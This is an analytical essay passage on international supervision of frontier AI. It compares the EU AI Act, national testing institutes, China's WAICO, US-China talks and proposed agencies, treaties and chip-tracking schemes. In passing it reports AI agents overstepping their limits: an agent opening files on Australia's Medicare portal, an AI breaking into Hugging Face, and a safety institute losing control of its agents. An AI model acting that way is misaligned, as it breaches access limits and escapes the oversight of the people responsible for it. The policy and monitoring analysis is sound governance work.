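| Requirement | UK institute | International network | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research and voluntary testing, including before release | Better testing methods | Binding, mainly for models on the EU market | Human rights, with most development exempt |
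| Reach | Companies that agree, and any model with public weights | Ten members, including the United States but not China | Any company selling models in the EU | States that ratify |
| Notice | Whatever companies tell it | None | Duty to notify large models and report serious incidents | None from developers |
| Access | By permission | Only through members | By legal right, including to source code | None |
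| Facilities | Strong | Those of its members | Limited, with test environments in preparation | None for testing |
| Standard | Its own tests, with no limit on danger | Shared testing practices | Legal duties and a code, with no agreed limit on danger | Broad principles |
| Verification | Independent tests | Joint exercises | Power to evaluate, with no reported use | Reports by states about themselves |
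| Power to act | None | None | Restriction, recall and fines | None over companies |
| Speed | Before release, if the company cooperates | Months between documents | First requests within a month of gaining powers | Years between reports |

Broadly, the expertise is in national institutes, mostly one in London, and the binding power is in a European law. The US also has binding power, as its order to Anthropic in June showed.

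The EU's reach weakens the third premise, that no existing forum has both legal power and testing facilities. The EU is a standing body of 27 states, so it counts as a forum, and it already has a strong mandate over models sold in Europe. If the Commission finishes its test environments and hires enough people to run them, the premise will be false for those models. That could happen without a new treaty or agreement from the United States or China. EU supervision would also cover Chinese developers that sell in Europe, whom the G7 cannot reach.

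American developers could respond by keeping models out of Europe. Few would want to give up so many customers permanently, but they might withhold their most dangerous models, which often go to a small group of users first. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the model, which the British institute could not test, was probably also outside the AI Act.

The US government could also block testing by the AI Office. Another order like the one in June, which covered every foreign national, would presumably shut out the office's testers. If the US government issued one while the Commission was demanding access to the same model, Anthropic could not obey both. The Commission could respond by barring the model from Europe, but the order would already have made it unavailable there.

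European rules offer limited help to people outside Europe. Under the code of practice, developers report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning about them. If that deadline had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI's report would have been due by about 17 August. However, the report would have gone to the European Commission, and Australians would have depended on the Commission to pass on the warning, much as they would have depended on California officials under that state's law.

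## Could existing forums be given what they lack?

The European Commission may soon have a mandate and testing facilities, but mainly for models on sale in Europe. The fourth premise, that no existing forum can acquire what it lacks in time, therefore depends largely on whether governments could extend or connect forums to cover development elsewhere. Scholars were debating a version of this question before ChatGPT existed, usually as a choice between one central AI body and many separate ones.

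### One body or many

In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of environmental, trade and security agreements to compare a central body with a dozen small ones. They found that a central body would have more political weight and be more efficient, since governments could negotiate in one place and pay for one secretariat. It would also help civil society groups, which often cannot afford to attend every forum.

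However, a central body is slow to set up and hard to change afterwards. Strict rules also put states off joining, while rules mild enough for everybody may achieve very little. Rigidity would be a problem for frontier AI. If a treaty fixed a computing-power limit, for example, its members would have to agree on a new threshold each time better training methods made the old one obsolete.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought other considerations depended on how the central body was designed. It might stop forum shopping, in which a state or company picks the forum with the most convenient rules. But forum shopping can help, since states stuck in one forum can make progress in another. Separate institutions also sometimes work out a sensible division of labour without anyone imposing it.

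They concluded that a well-designed central body could do good if it covered a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue and advised watching whether the institutions organised themselves. Six years later there are only a few signs of this, such as the G7 handing its company reports to the OECD.

Their condition about coherent issues is easier to meet with a narrow mandate. AI governance in general includes copyright, hiring software and weapons, and one institution would probably handle that mixture badly. Examining the few companies that train frontier models is a much narrower job. The common argument that AI is too varied for a single institution is therefore a much weaker objection to a supervisor of frontier developers than to a world agency for all of AI.

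### Three plans for using what exists

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, describe the present institutions as a weak regime complex, with some links between bodies that mostly work separately. They propose strengthening it by having the bodies align their targets, share information and create ways to resolve conflicts. They generally prefer this to founding new institutions. For expert guidance, they suggest the OECD as a stopgap, because it is good at producing indicators and rankings that put pressure on governments. Some states might ignore a mostly European organisation, so the G20, which includes China, could delegate projects to the OECD, as it has done with international tax.

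They think an "IAEA for AI" is unviable because it would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work, and because AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. Both points look weaker now. EU law lets the Commission demand access to private models, and Belfield's figures on the chip supply chain suggest that frontier AI does have physical bottlenecks. Their worry that large companies would capture such an agency is harder to answer, though it also applies to the OECD, which depends on what companies choose to report.

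Roberts and colleagues' main precedent is climate policy, where they see a better approach than relying only on central bargaining. After governments failed to reach a strong global deal at Copenhagen in 2009, local governments and companies took more of the initiative, while the IPCC supplied common evidence. Chesterman cites climate change as a warning, because governments still struggle to act even though the crisis is slow and scientific agreement is fairly clear.

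The warning seems more apt for frontier AI. A tonne of carbon saved in one city helps regardless of what other cities do, so many small efforts add up. Supervision does not add up in the same way, because carefully examining nine developers does little to prevent an accident at a tenth that nobody examines.

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, start from the jobs that need doing and would divide four functions among several institutions:

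- building scientific understanding of AI
- setting norms and standards
- sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries
- promoting collective security, including responses to destabilising uses of AI

Each function could have different members. Some functions need every state to take part, while others might work better among a few countries with relevant expertise, and companies could formally join some bodies. Governments would adapt existing institutions more often than create new ones. They could also begin with non-binding agreements, which would save years of treaty negotiations.

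Supervising developers is not a separate function on this list. Parts of it would fall under standards and parts under security. If an inspector found that a model could break into protected networks, the standards and security institutions might both claim the case, or each might leave it to the other. Klein and Patrick acknowledge that a regime complex can have gaps and duplication because nobody directs it. They propose that countries agree on shared principles at the start, which would help but would not settle which institution gets the inspector's report. They also want international backstops for cases where governments cannot or will not regulate, which is closer to what a supervisor would do.

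Brookings considers consolidation premature and compares AI governance to the internet, where data can travel by many routes and still arrives when one link fails. Similarly, if one of several parallel forums suffered a setback, the others could continue, and governments could learn from whichever experiments succeeded.

The comparison works for spreading information but not for gaining access to models. A message can reach its destination by many routes, but outsiders can see OpenAI's internal test records only if the company lets them or a government with power over it forces it to, and adding forums does not change that. The internet also has a central coordinator for domain names, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), because the same name cannot usefully lead to two unrelated sites. Brookings fairly presents ICANN as proof that stakeholders can organise themselves,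 but it is also an example of a decentralised system that needed a central body for one narrow job.

Measured against the nine requirements, the options compare roughly as follows.

| Option | What it would help supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A central body, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp discuss it | Mandate, a common standard and power, if states accept strict rules | Reach and speed |
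| A stronger regime complex (Roberts and colleagues) | Standard, better notice between institutions, and reach if the G20 takes part | Access, verification and power over developers |
| Four functions divided among bodies (Klein and Patrick) | Standard, flexible reach, speed, and a possible mandate over security threats | Who gets access to models, and who acts on the results |
| A network of forums (Brookings) | Speed, wider notice of risks, and facilities spread over several centres | Access, verification and power, which stay mainly with governments |

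The three decentralised plans are most useful for things that institutions can achieve by talking to each other, and less useful where somebody has to compel a company. That is understandable, because they address AI governance as a whole and were not designed to set up a supervisor. But anyone who uses them to reject the fourth premise has to add a source of legal power to them.

National law could be that source. Canada could require its developers to give notice of large training runs and let officials test the models, and the OECD could review the regulator's work, as ICAO does in aviation.

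The arrangement would need little more than a Canadian law and the OECD's agreement to carry out reviews. But it would cover OpenAI and Anthropic only if the United States passed a similar law.

### Blocks and exits

States can usually stop a forum from acquiring powers they dislike, or exempt themselves if it does. G7 leaders have to agree on their texts. The OECD normally needs the agreement of all its members, and a decision does not bind a member that abstains. The United States could therefore prevent the OECD from making company reports compulsory, or abstain and be exempt. It could use its veto in the Security Council.

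Treaties usually let members leave. A state can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, a government that thought a rival was about to overtake it in AI could withdraw when inspections mattered most.

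The EU has a more useful decision rule. Most of its laws need the European Parliament's approval and a qualified majority of member states, usually 15 of the 27 with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. No single government could stop the EU from closing the gap in the AI Act for models that companies use only internally. But new law takes time. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Chesterman notes that it was formally adopted three years later. The EU would also find it hard to enforce rules on a model kept on computers in California, unless it made compliance a condition of selling the company's other models in Europe.

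Some existing bodies have gained powers quickly. The Financial Action Task Force took on terrorist financing within two months of the attacks of September 2001. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, however, the IAEA's Board took until 1997 to approve the model for additional protocols, which help inspectors look for undeclared activities. Each state could still choose whether to accept one.

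These changes followed a shock and mainly targeted terrorists and states suspected of cheating. Supervision of frontier AI would target successful companies in the most powerful member states, so even a serious accident might not produce the same agreement.

A new body would have a similar problem. Its founders could write majority voting into its statute and make leaving difficult, but a government that expected to lose the votes could decline to join. When UN talks failed to produce a ban on landmines in the 1990s, for example, supporters of a ban negotiated outside the UN and had a treaty ready to sign in December 1997, about 14 months after Canada proposed it. The treaty has greatly reduced the use of landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

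### Who holds the power

According to press reports of the UN Panel's findings, two countries, presumably the United States and China, hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind leading AI systems. They have only 2 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, so a large majority can vote for supervision without the support of the countries where most of it would have to happen.

Matthijs Maas, who helped write the 2020 comparison of central and fragmented governance, has since published the book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). According to Chesterman's review, Maas rejects both the pessimistic view that AI is too speculative or too inevitable to govern and the search for a single blueprint. He studies how technology changes society, how AI disrupts governance, and how overlapping institutions affect one another. He is fairly hopeful about the overlap because separate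 institutions can experiment and learn from each other. For advanced AI, he would focus on what systems can do rather than ban particular techniques, and he thinks small, like-minded groups could agree on norms that later become the basis for wider cooperation.

Chesterman objects that institutional design cannot be separated from who holds power. He found the word "we" more than 400 times in the book and thinks it makes it unclear who is supposed to act. Governments, international organisations and AI companies have different kinds of power and often little reason to use it for the same purpose. Even when governments agree, they can be timid with companies. In the UN's Global Digital Compact, they committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

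He does not think states are powerless. American export controls have restricted other countries' access to advanced chips. But state power can be unreliable. In January 2025, the Biden administration added controls on the weights of certain closed models, but the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. An international forum that relied on the rule would have lost that support within months.

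Chesterman also argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. He allows that swift action is sometimes possible without one, as with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. If he is right about the general pattern, it would be unusual for any institution to start supervising AI before the first AI disaster.

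His objection is a persuasive reason to doubt that better design will be enough. Maas could reply that good designs are still worth having, because governments that suddenly want to act will need something to adopt. The objection also gives no reason to prefer a new agency to an existing one. If states founded the agency that Chesterman and Hall propose, the same few companies would still decide what to build, and the same few governments would still have legal power over them.

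### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded a new body. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Guey and colleagues interpret this as dissatisfied states building a new institution to contest the rules of the established ones. Under China's proposal, any sovereign state could join, whatever its political system, and the organisation would focus on development and on spreading access to AI. The G7 and GPAI, by contrast, tie their work on AI to democratic values and human rights.

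On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories besides China include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No member of the G7 or the EU signed, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

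Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force, although that may only be when Russia's own acceptance took effect.

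WAICO has also held a first summit, in Beijing, where Iranian officials suggested a department for ethical issues, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Its organisation still seems to be taking shape. In June, before the signing, Guey and colleagues found that nobody had yet specified who would pay for it or how it would make decisions.

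WAICO's published tasks have little to do with supervision. Klerk.ru lists exchanges of experience and technology, coordination of national strategies, joint research and education, and the use of AI in industry and medicine, but not examining developers. The Business Times argues that WAICO could shape how AI is used around the world without having authority. This is plausible because a country that gets its models and training from China may adopt Chinese practices without any binding rule. But it would not give WAICO the influence over AI developers that a supervisor needs.

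WAICO provides evidence for both sides of the argument about a new body. Founding an organisation need not take decades, since WAICO's supporters went from a proposal to a signed agreement in ten days less than a year, while UN members needed 11 months just to settle the terms of reference for a panel and a meeting. But China managed this quickly by starting with willing states and giving the organisation a broad purpose that few of them would find threatening, and it did not have to persuade the United States to admit foreign inspectors to AI laboratories.

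WAICO also makes a universal supervisor harder to create. A Western-led agency would now compete with it for members, and a government that disliked one organisation's rules could turn to the other. Klein and Patrick had warned two years earlier that dissatisfied countries, particularly rivals such as the United States and China, might create alternative institutions that undermined the original ones. However, WAICO includes China, while the G7 and the network of testing institutes do not. If China ever wanted to tell other governments about incidents at its own companies, it could do so through WAICO.

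### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have most of the computing power, have also started to deal with each other directly on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that their officials had discussed AI during trade consultations. A few days later, President Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House, and they agreed to set up an AI safety channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

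On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue intended to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

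That would be a useful start on two of the nine requirements, notice and a common standard. But a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold for alerts, officials would have to decide case by case whether an incident was serious enough to admit to a rival, and they would have strong reasons to decide it was not.

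Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Xi's call for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

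The clearest announced result concerned military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This broadens President Biden and Xi's November 2024 promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is worth having, but it limits what armed forces do with AI and places no new duty on the companies that develop it. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

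In AsiaOne's account of the interview, Bessent did not say whether the alert channel was working or whether the two sides had exchanged testing methods. The dialogue is too new to call a failure, since Trump and Xi agreed to the channel only about two months earlier. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Two states instead of 193

Roberts and colleagues observe that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks of AI, leaving aside whether other countries would consider it legitimate. If two countries really hold about 90 percent of the relevant computing power, an agreement between them could cover most frontier development. Each already has legal power over its own companies.

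The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. Inspections began the following summer. Each side posted inspectors outside a factory in the other's territory, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what left it. The two rivals gave each other more intrusive inspection rights than many states grant international agencies.

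But the treaty took years to negotiate. Talks began in 1981, and the Soviet side walked out in 1983 and stayed away for more than a year. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

Missiles were also easier to inspect than AI models. An American inspector at the gate in Votkinsk could measure what left the factory without learning how to build a better missile. An inspector who could copy a model's weights might take the company's most valuable asset. The two governments could reduce this risk by checking data centres and chips, which would reveal large training runs without exposing the models. They could then test their own companies' models and exchange the results. However, each would have to trust the other's results, so the arrangement would verify that a training run had taken place but not that the model was safe.

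An agreement between two states would also leave other states dependent on those two. Australia would not have learned from an alert channel between Washington and Beijing that an American agent had opened files on its Medicare portal. The two governments might agree to keep some incidents secret. Developers elsewhere, such as Mistral AI in France, would fall outside the agreement, and their number could grow if training a capable model became cheaper.

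Even so, an agreement between the United States and China could probably provide a mandate faster than negotiations among all UN members, which mainly lack those two countries' consent. Brookings likewise expects no broader consensus on military AI until the two agree. If they did agree on supervision, existing forums could extend the arrangement to other states. For example, the network of testing institutes could admit China, or the Security Council could require every state to report incidents.

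The fourth premise is therefore too strong. The EU may acquire what it lacks within a few years for models sold in Europe, and other forums could gain a good deal if the American and Chinese governments wanted them to. The premise is probably true for now of models that American and Chinese companies don't release, but the lack of consent from those governments would limit a new agency just as much.

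## Proposals for a new international body, and what the G7's words lend them

A new agency would need something to offer the American and Chinese governments, or a way to work without them. Proposals made since 2023 differ widely on how to do this. The Institute for Law & AI reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them by function into seven types, several of which have little to do with supervision. A panel that summarises research or a fund that gives poorer countries access to AI might be worth having, but neither would examine developers. Most of the designs that would examine them aim to coordinate national regulation, enforce restrictions, or bring research together in one place.

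Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), divide the work among four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement, an AI Safety Project would do technical research, and a Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire AI systems and distribute them to underserved groups. Only the fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would come close to supervising AI development. It would set standards for the most advanced models and might monitor compliance. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Ho and colleagues saw three difficulties for this organization: setting and updating standards fast enough, persuading states to take part, and deciding which challenges to focus on.

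### Inspecting companies

On 22 May 2023, two days after the G7 leaders published their communiqué, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an international authority like the IAEA to oversee projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models. The proposal was a blog post and did not explain how the authority would get its members and staff. If the United States did not join, the authority's inspectors could not enter OpenAI's offices.

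Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency in five phases. It would develop standards, monitor compliance, and spread the benefits of AI.

1. National testing institutes evaluate the next generation of frontier models.
2. The network of institutes shares data and settles on common methods.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards and risk thresholds.
4. The agency starts to monitor compliance, at first by comparing what companies publish with what independent testers find.
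5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

Since Belfield wrote this in September 2024, the institutes have made good progress on testing models and some on common methods. The third phase has stalled because the summits after Seoul did little for supervision and governments still haven't agreed on a threshold. Monitoring could start without a threshold, but the agency could then only check companies against their own promises.

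Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and leave out China, partly because the United States and its allies fear espionage. The agency would then have no access to developers in Shanghai, and its members might resent accepting limits that a rival ignored. If the United States did not join, the agency would have few frontier developers to inspect.

### Certifying states

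Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, with trade rules to enforce certification. International inspectors would not enter most companies.

1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian frontier AI.
2. Each state requires licences for frontier models, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
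3. The organisation examines the state's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the state if both are good enough.
4. Certified states refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
5. They may also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified states.

Suppose Canada passes the right laws but hires too few people to enforce them, so the organisation withholds its certificate. A Japanese carmaker uses a Canadian company's model in its navigation software. Germany, which is certified, has to turn the cars away until the carmaker switches to another model. The Canadian company loses a customer and cannot import new chips for its data centre in Canada. It has a good reason to ask its government for a better regulator, although no foreign inspector has seen its model.

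Trager and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which states must adopt the trade restrictions to get certified. Germany would then risk its own certificate if it let the cars in. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. The stricter version would make punishment the default, so governments would have to make an effort to withhold it. Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties tied to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

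The trade rule would be hard to apply to some products. An official could probably find out which model runs a car's navigation system, but not which model an engineer consulted when designing the brakes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Verification is also a problem, because the organisation would mainly check regulators. If the Canadian regulator missed a secret training run, the organisation would probably miss it too. In states without a capable regulator, it could monitor companies directly, but only at the state's request. This partly answers the objection that few countries have a regulator worth auditing.

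If the United States stayed out, certified states would have to give up products made with American AI, which might hurt them more than it hurt the Americans. They could do without Chinese AI more easily, but China exports so many manufactured goods that importers would want exceptions. Trager and colleagues warn that under the stricter version, if a few large markets left, others could follow in a cascade.

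### Computing power as evidence

Belfield would back his agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with the agency's standards. Only a few governments would have to cooperate, because the crucial suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would not help a state for long, since its chips would soon be out of date.

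The agreement would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity and records who owns it. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could then visit data centres and look for a random sample of the chips that should be there. Their chance of noticing a problem would be

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number checked)

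Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1 percent of them elsewhere. Inspectors who checked 300 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the company had moved only 0.1 percent, their chance would fall to about 26 percent. But that would be 100 chips, far too few to train a frontier model unless many owners did the same.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location from a distance by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to go both ways, so

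maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be less than 500 kilometres away, and one 8,000 kilometres away could not reply in under 80 milliseconds. A chip diverted from Europe to China would therefore take tens of milliseconds longer to respond, rather than the few microseconds Belfield gives, which makes the method look better than he suggests.

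A similar test could show whether a chip is busy. An auditor sends calculations to randomly chosen chips, and a late result suggests that the chip is doing other work. The test doesn't reveal what that work is, which protects the company's secrets. But the auditor would need records or a visit to find out whether the chip is training an undeclared model or being used to answer customers' questions.

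Of these methods, Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible, followed by remote sensing (such as satellite images of data centres), inspections, and finally changes to the chips themselves. Changes to chips need more research and might require owners to modify or replace those they already have.

The largest training runs could be hard to hide because of their size alone. Belfield cites a projection that a run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as many operations as the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. He concedes that monitoring computing power would be much less useful if better algorithms made such runs unnecessary, or if companies learned to spread them over many sites.

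China might well stay out of the chip agreement. Belfield expects its absence to matter little at first because he thinks China is years, if not decades, from making equivalent chips itself. If China did make them, it could train models on chips that nobody else was tracking. The agreement could hardly survive without the United States, whose companies design many of the chips and own many of the largest data centres.

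### Pausing or banning development

A supervisor could also use the computing power needed to train a model to decide whether it requires permission. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and found thresholds from 10²¹ operations, in one draft treaty, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. A 2023 American executive order used 10²⁶ for its reporting requirements. If a company's computers needed 100 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, they could complete one of 10²¹ in about a minute and a half. A treaty with the lowest threshold would therefore cover a large part of AI research as well as the frontier companies.

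The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would let testing institutes set and revise the threshold above which they examine models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check a developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

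For the imaginary Canadian company, this could mean a test in the third month of training, before its engineers started using the unfinished model. The institutes would still have to decide what counts as unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that the institutes could require a safety case, in which the developer presents evidence that each risk is below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, say that a new reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious core damage. AI developers do not yet have a reliable way to calculate a comparable figure.

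National security would also limit who could do the testing. An institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. Britain, which has the better-funded institute, would depend on the American one to assess OpenAI's models. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective. Without them, it could pause a developer in Canada or France while the leading companies carried on.

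Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would go much further and let only one institution in the world develop the most advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.) Everyone else would have to stop at a limit, which they suggest setting at 10²⁴ operations. Belfield's figure for GPT-4 is about 20 times that, so the ban would have applied to models that companies were already making.

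The joint facility would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for safer ways to build them. It would move on to stronger models only after proving the existing ones safe. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would undergo strict background checks. Member states would share the benefits, starting perhaps with medical discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible location because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

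They would enforce the ban mainly through cloud companies, which would refuse to run anything above the limit, and member states would check one another's enforcement. They say no country would need a new domestic monitoring system because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. But Google is both a cloud company and a frontier developer, so it would be policing itself.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to their proposal. They recognise that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and offer a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from their treaty. That seems wise because the UK AI Security Institute's accident showed that a public body devoted to safety can lose control of AI agents, and a facility with a monopoly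 would have no peer to check its work.

The absence of a great power would also weaken MAGIC more than the other proposals. If China stayed out, members would have halted their own companies' work while Chinese developers continued. Hausenloy and colleagues propose denying non-members advanced chips, but this might only slow a country that could make its own. If the United States stayed out, most of the leading companies would be free to ignore the ban.

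### Starting with a coalition

Altman returned to the subject on 2 July 2026, calling for a "simple framework" and an American-led forum of governments, independent experts and others. Judging by Chesterman and Hall's description, this was much milder than the inspectorate he and his colleagues had wanted in 2023. Four days later, Chesterman and Hall complained that he had left out the UN. They called the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but said other countries could start an agency first, including Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states.

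The proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency would give the network of testing institutes a permanent home and share the network's expertise with poorer countries. It could therefore begin with experienced staff and shared methods. Like the network, it would have no right to examine a company's model. As described, it would promote common standards for monitoring and incident reports, but would have no way to verify compliance.

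Chesterman had earlier proposed a tougher agency, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It would have enforced a "red line" against lethal autonomous weapons and uncontrollable AI, and developed the ability to trace rogue AI to the people responsible. That ability could have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, when it knew an AI had broken in but didn't know whose it was.

The coalition could gain some influence over American and Chinese developers by adopting the trade rule proposed by Trager and colleagues, who also suggest starting with a small group. Together, Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf states would be customers that even OpenAI could not easily ignore.

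At UN meetings later in 2026, Amodei and Guterres called for stronger checks on AI, but neither proposed a design as complete as those from 2023 and 2024.

### The nine requirements applied

The ratings below assume that states adopt each design as its supporters describe it. "Open" means that the proposal leaves the matter largely unsettled.

| Requirement | OpenAI founders | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Trager and colleagues | Conditional treaty | MAGIC | Chesterman and Hall |
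|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes, for civilian AI | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Reach | Open | Probably not China | States that want trade | Needs the US and China | Needs nearly everyone | Not the US or China at first |
| Notice | Open | Yes | Yes, to national regulators | Yes | Yes, through cloud companies | Partly |
| Access | Yes | Partly | Through national regulators | Yes | Yes | No |
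| Facilities | Open | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Standard | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Verification | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Power to act | Yes | Yes, over chips | Yes, through trade | Yes, through states | Yes | No |
| Speed | Open | Slow at first | Depends on regulators | Yes, if tests keep up | Yes | Open |

Every design is rated "partly" on whether it provides a standard. The designs include thresholds for computing power or ways to agree on safety rules, but none includes an accepted test of when a model is too dangerous. A new agency would not solve that problem, though it might lead more people to work on it.

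The strongest designs on paper also need the most from the United States and China. MAGIC and the conditional treaty would meet most of the requirements if both countries joined, but very few in practice otherwise. Chesterman and Hall's agency is weaker but could open sooner.

### Objections to a new agency

Companies are likely to worry about their secrets, which Belfield says is why the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Of these designs, certification best addresses that worry, because a company's own government would do the inspecting. But a change in standards could still reveal a secret. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, regulators would want to lower their threshold, which could alert rivals to the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could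 recommend a new standard without explaining it, much as governments give intelligence to the IAEA without revealing their sources, though they admit that an unexplained recommendation may persuade fewer people.

A new agency could also become a tool of its strongest members. Trager and colleagues would consider reserving places on its board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They argue that powerful states may refuse to join a body they cannot influence. This is realistic, but the governments most in need of supervision would then help run the supervisor. The Institute for Law & AI reports a related objection, that central control over frontier AI would entrench today's leading companies. That seems a serious problem for MAGIC, whose facility would have no competitors. It is less serious for the other designs, because a high threshold would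 exempt smaller developers.

Critics of the IAEA comparison say that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed anyway. Belfield replies that the main governments do see a possible threat to national security, that training a frontier model takes enormous physical installations, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. His second and third replies are fairly convincing, but later events have weakened the first. In 2026 the US government treated two of Anthropic's models as a security matter and still rejected international control, so governments can agree that AI is dangerous without wanting anyone else to supervise it.

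Trager and colleagues identify a more important difference. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, which made the IAEA easier to run. The leading AI powers also share some interests, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but each would like to see inside the other's laboratories without opening its own.

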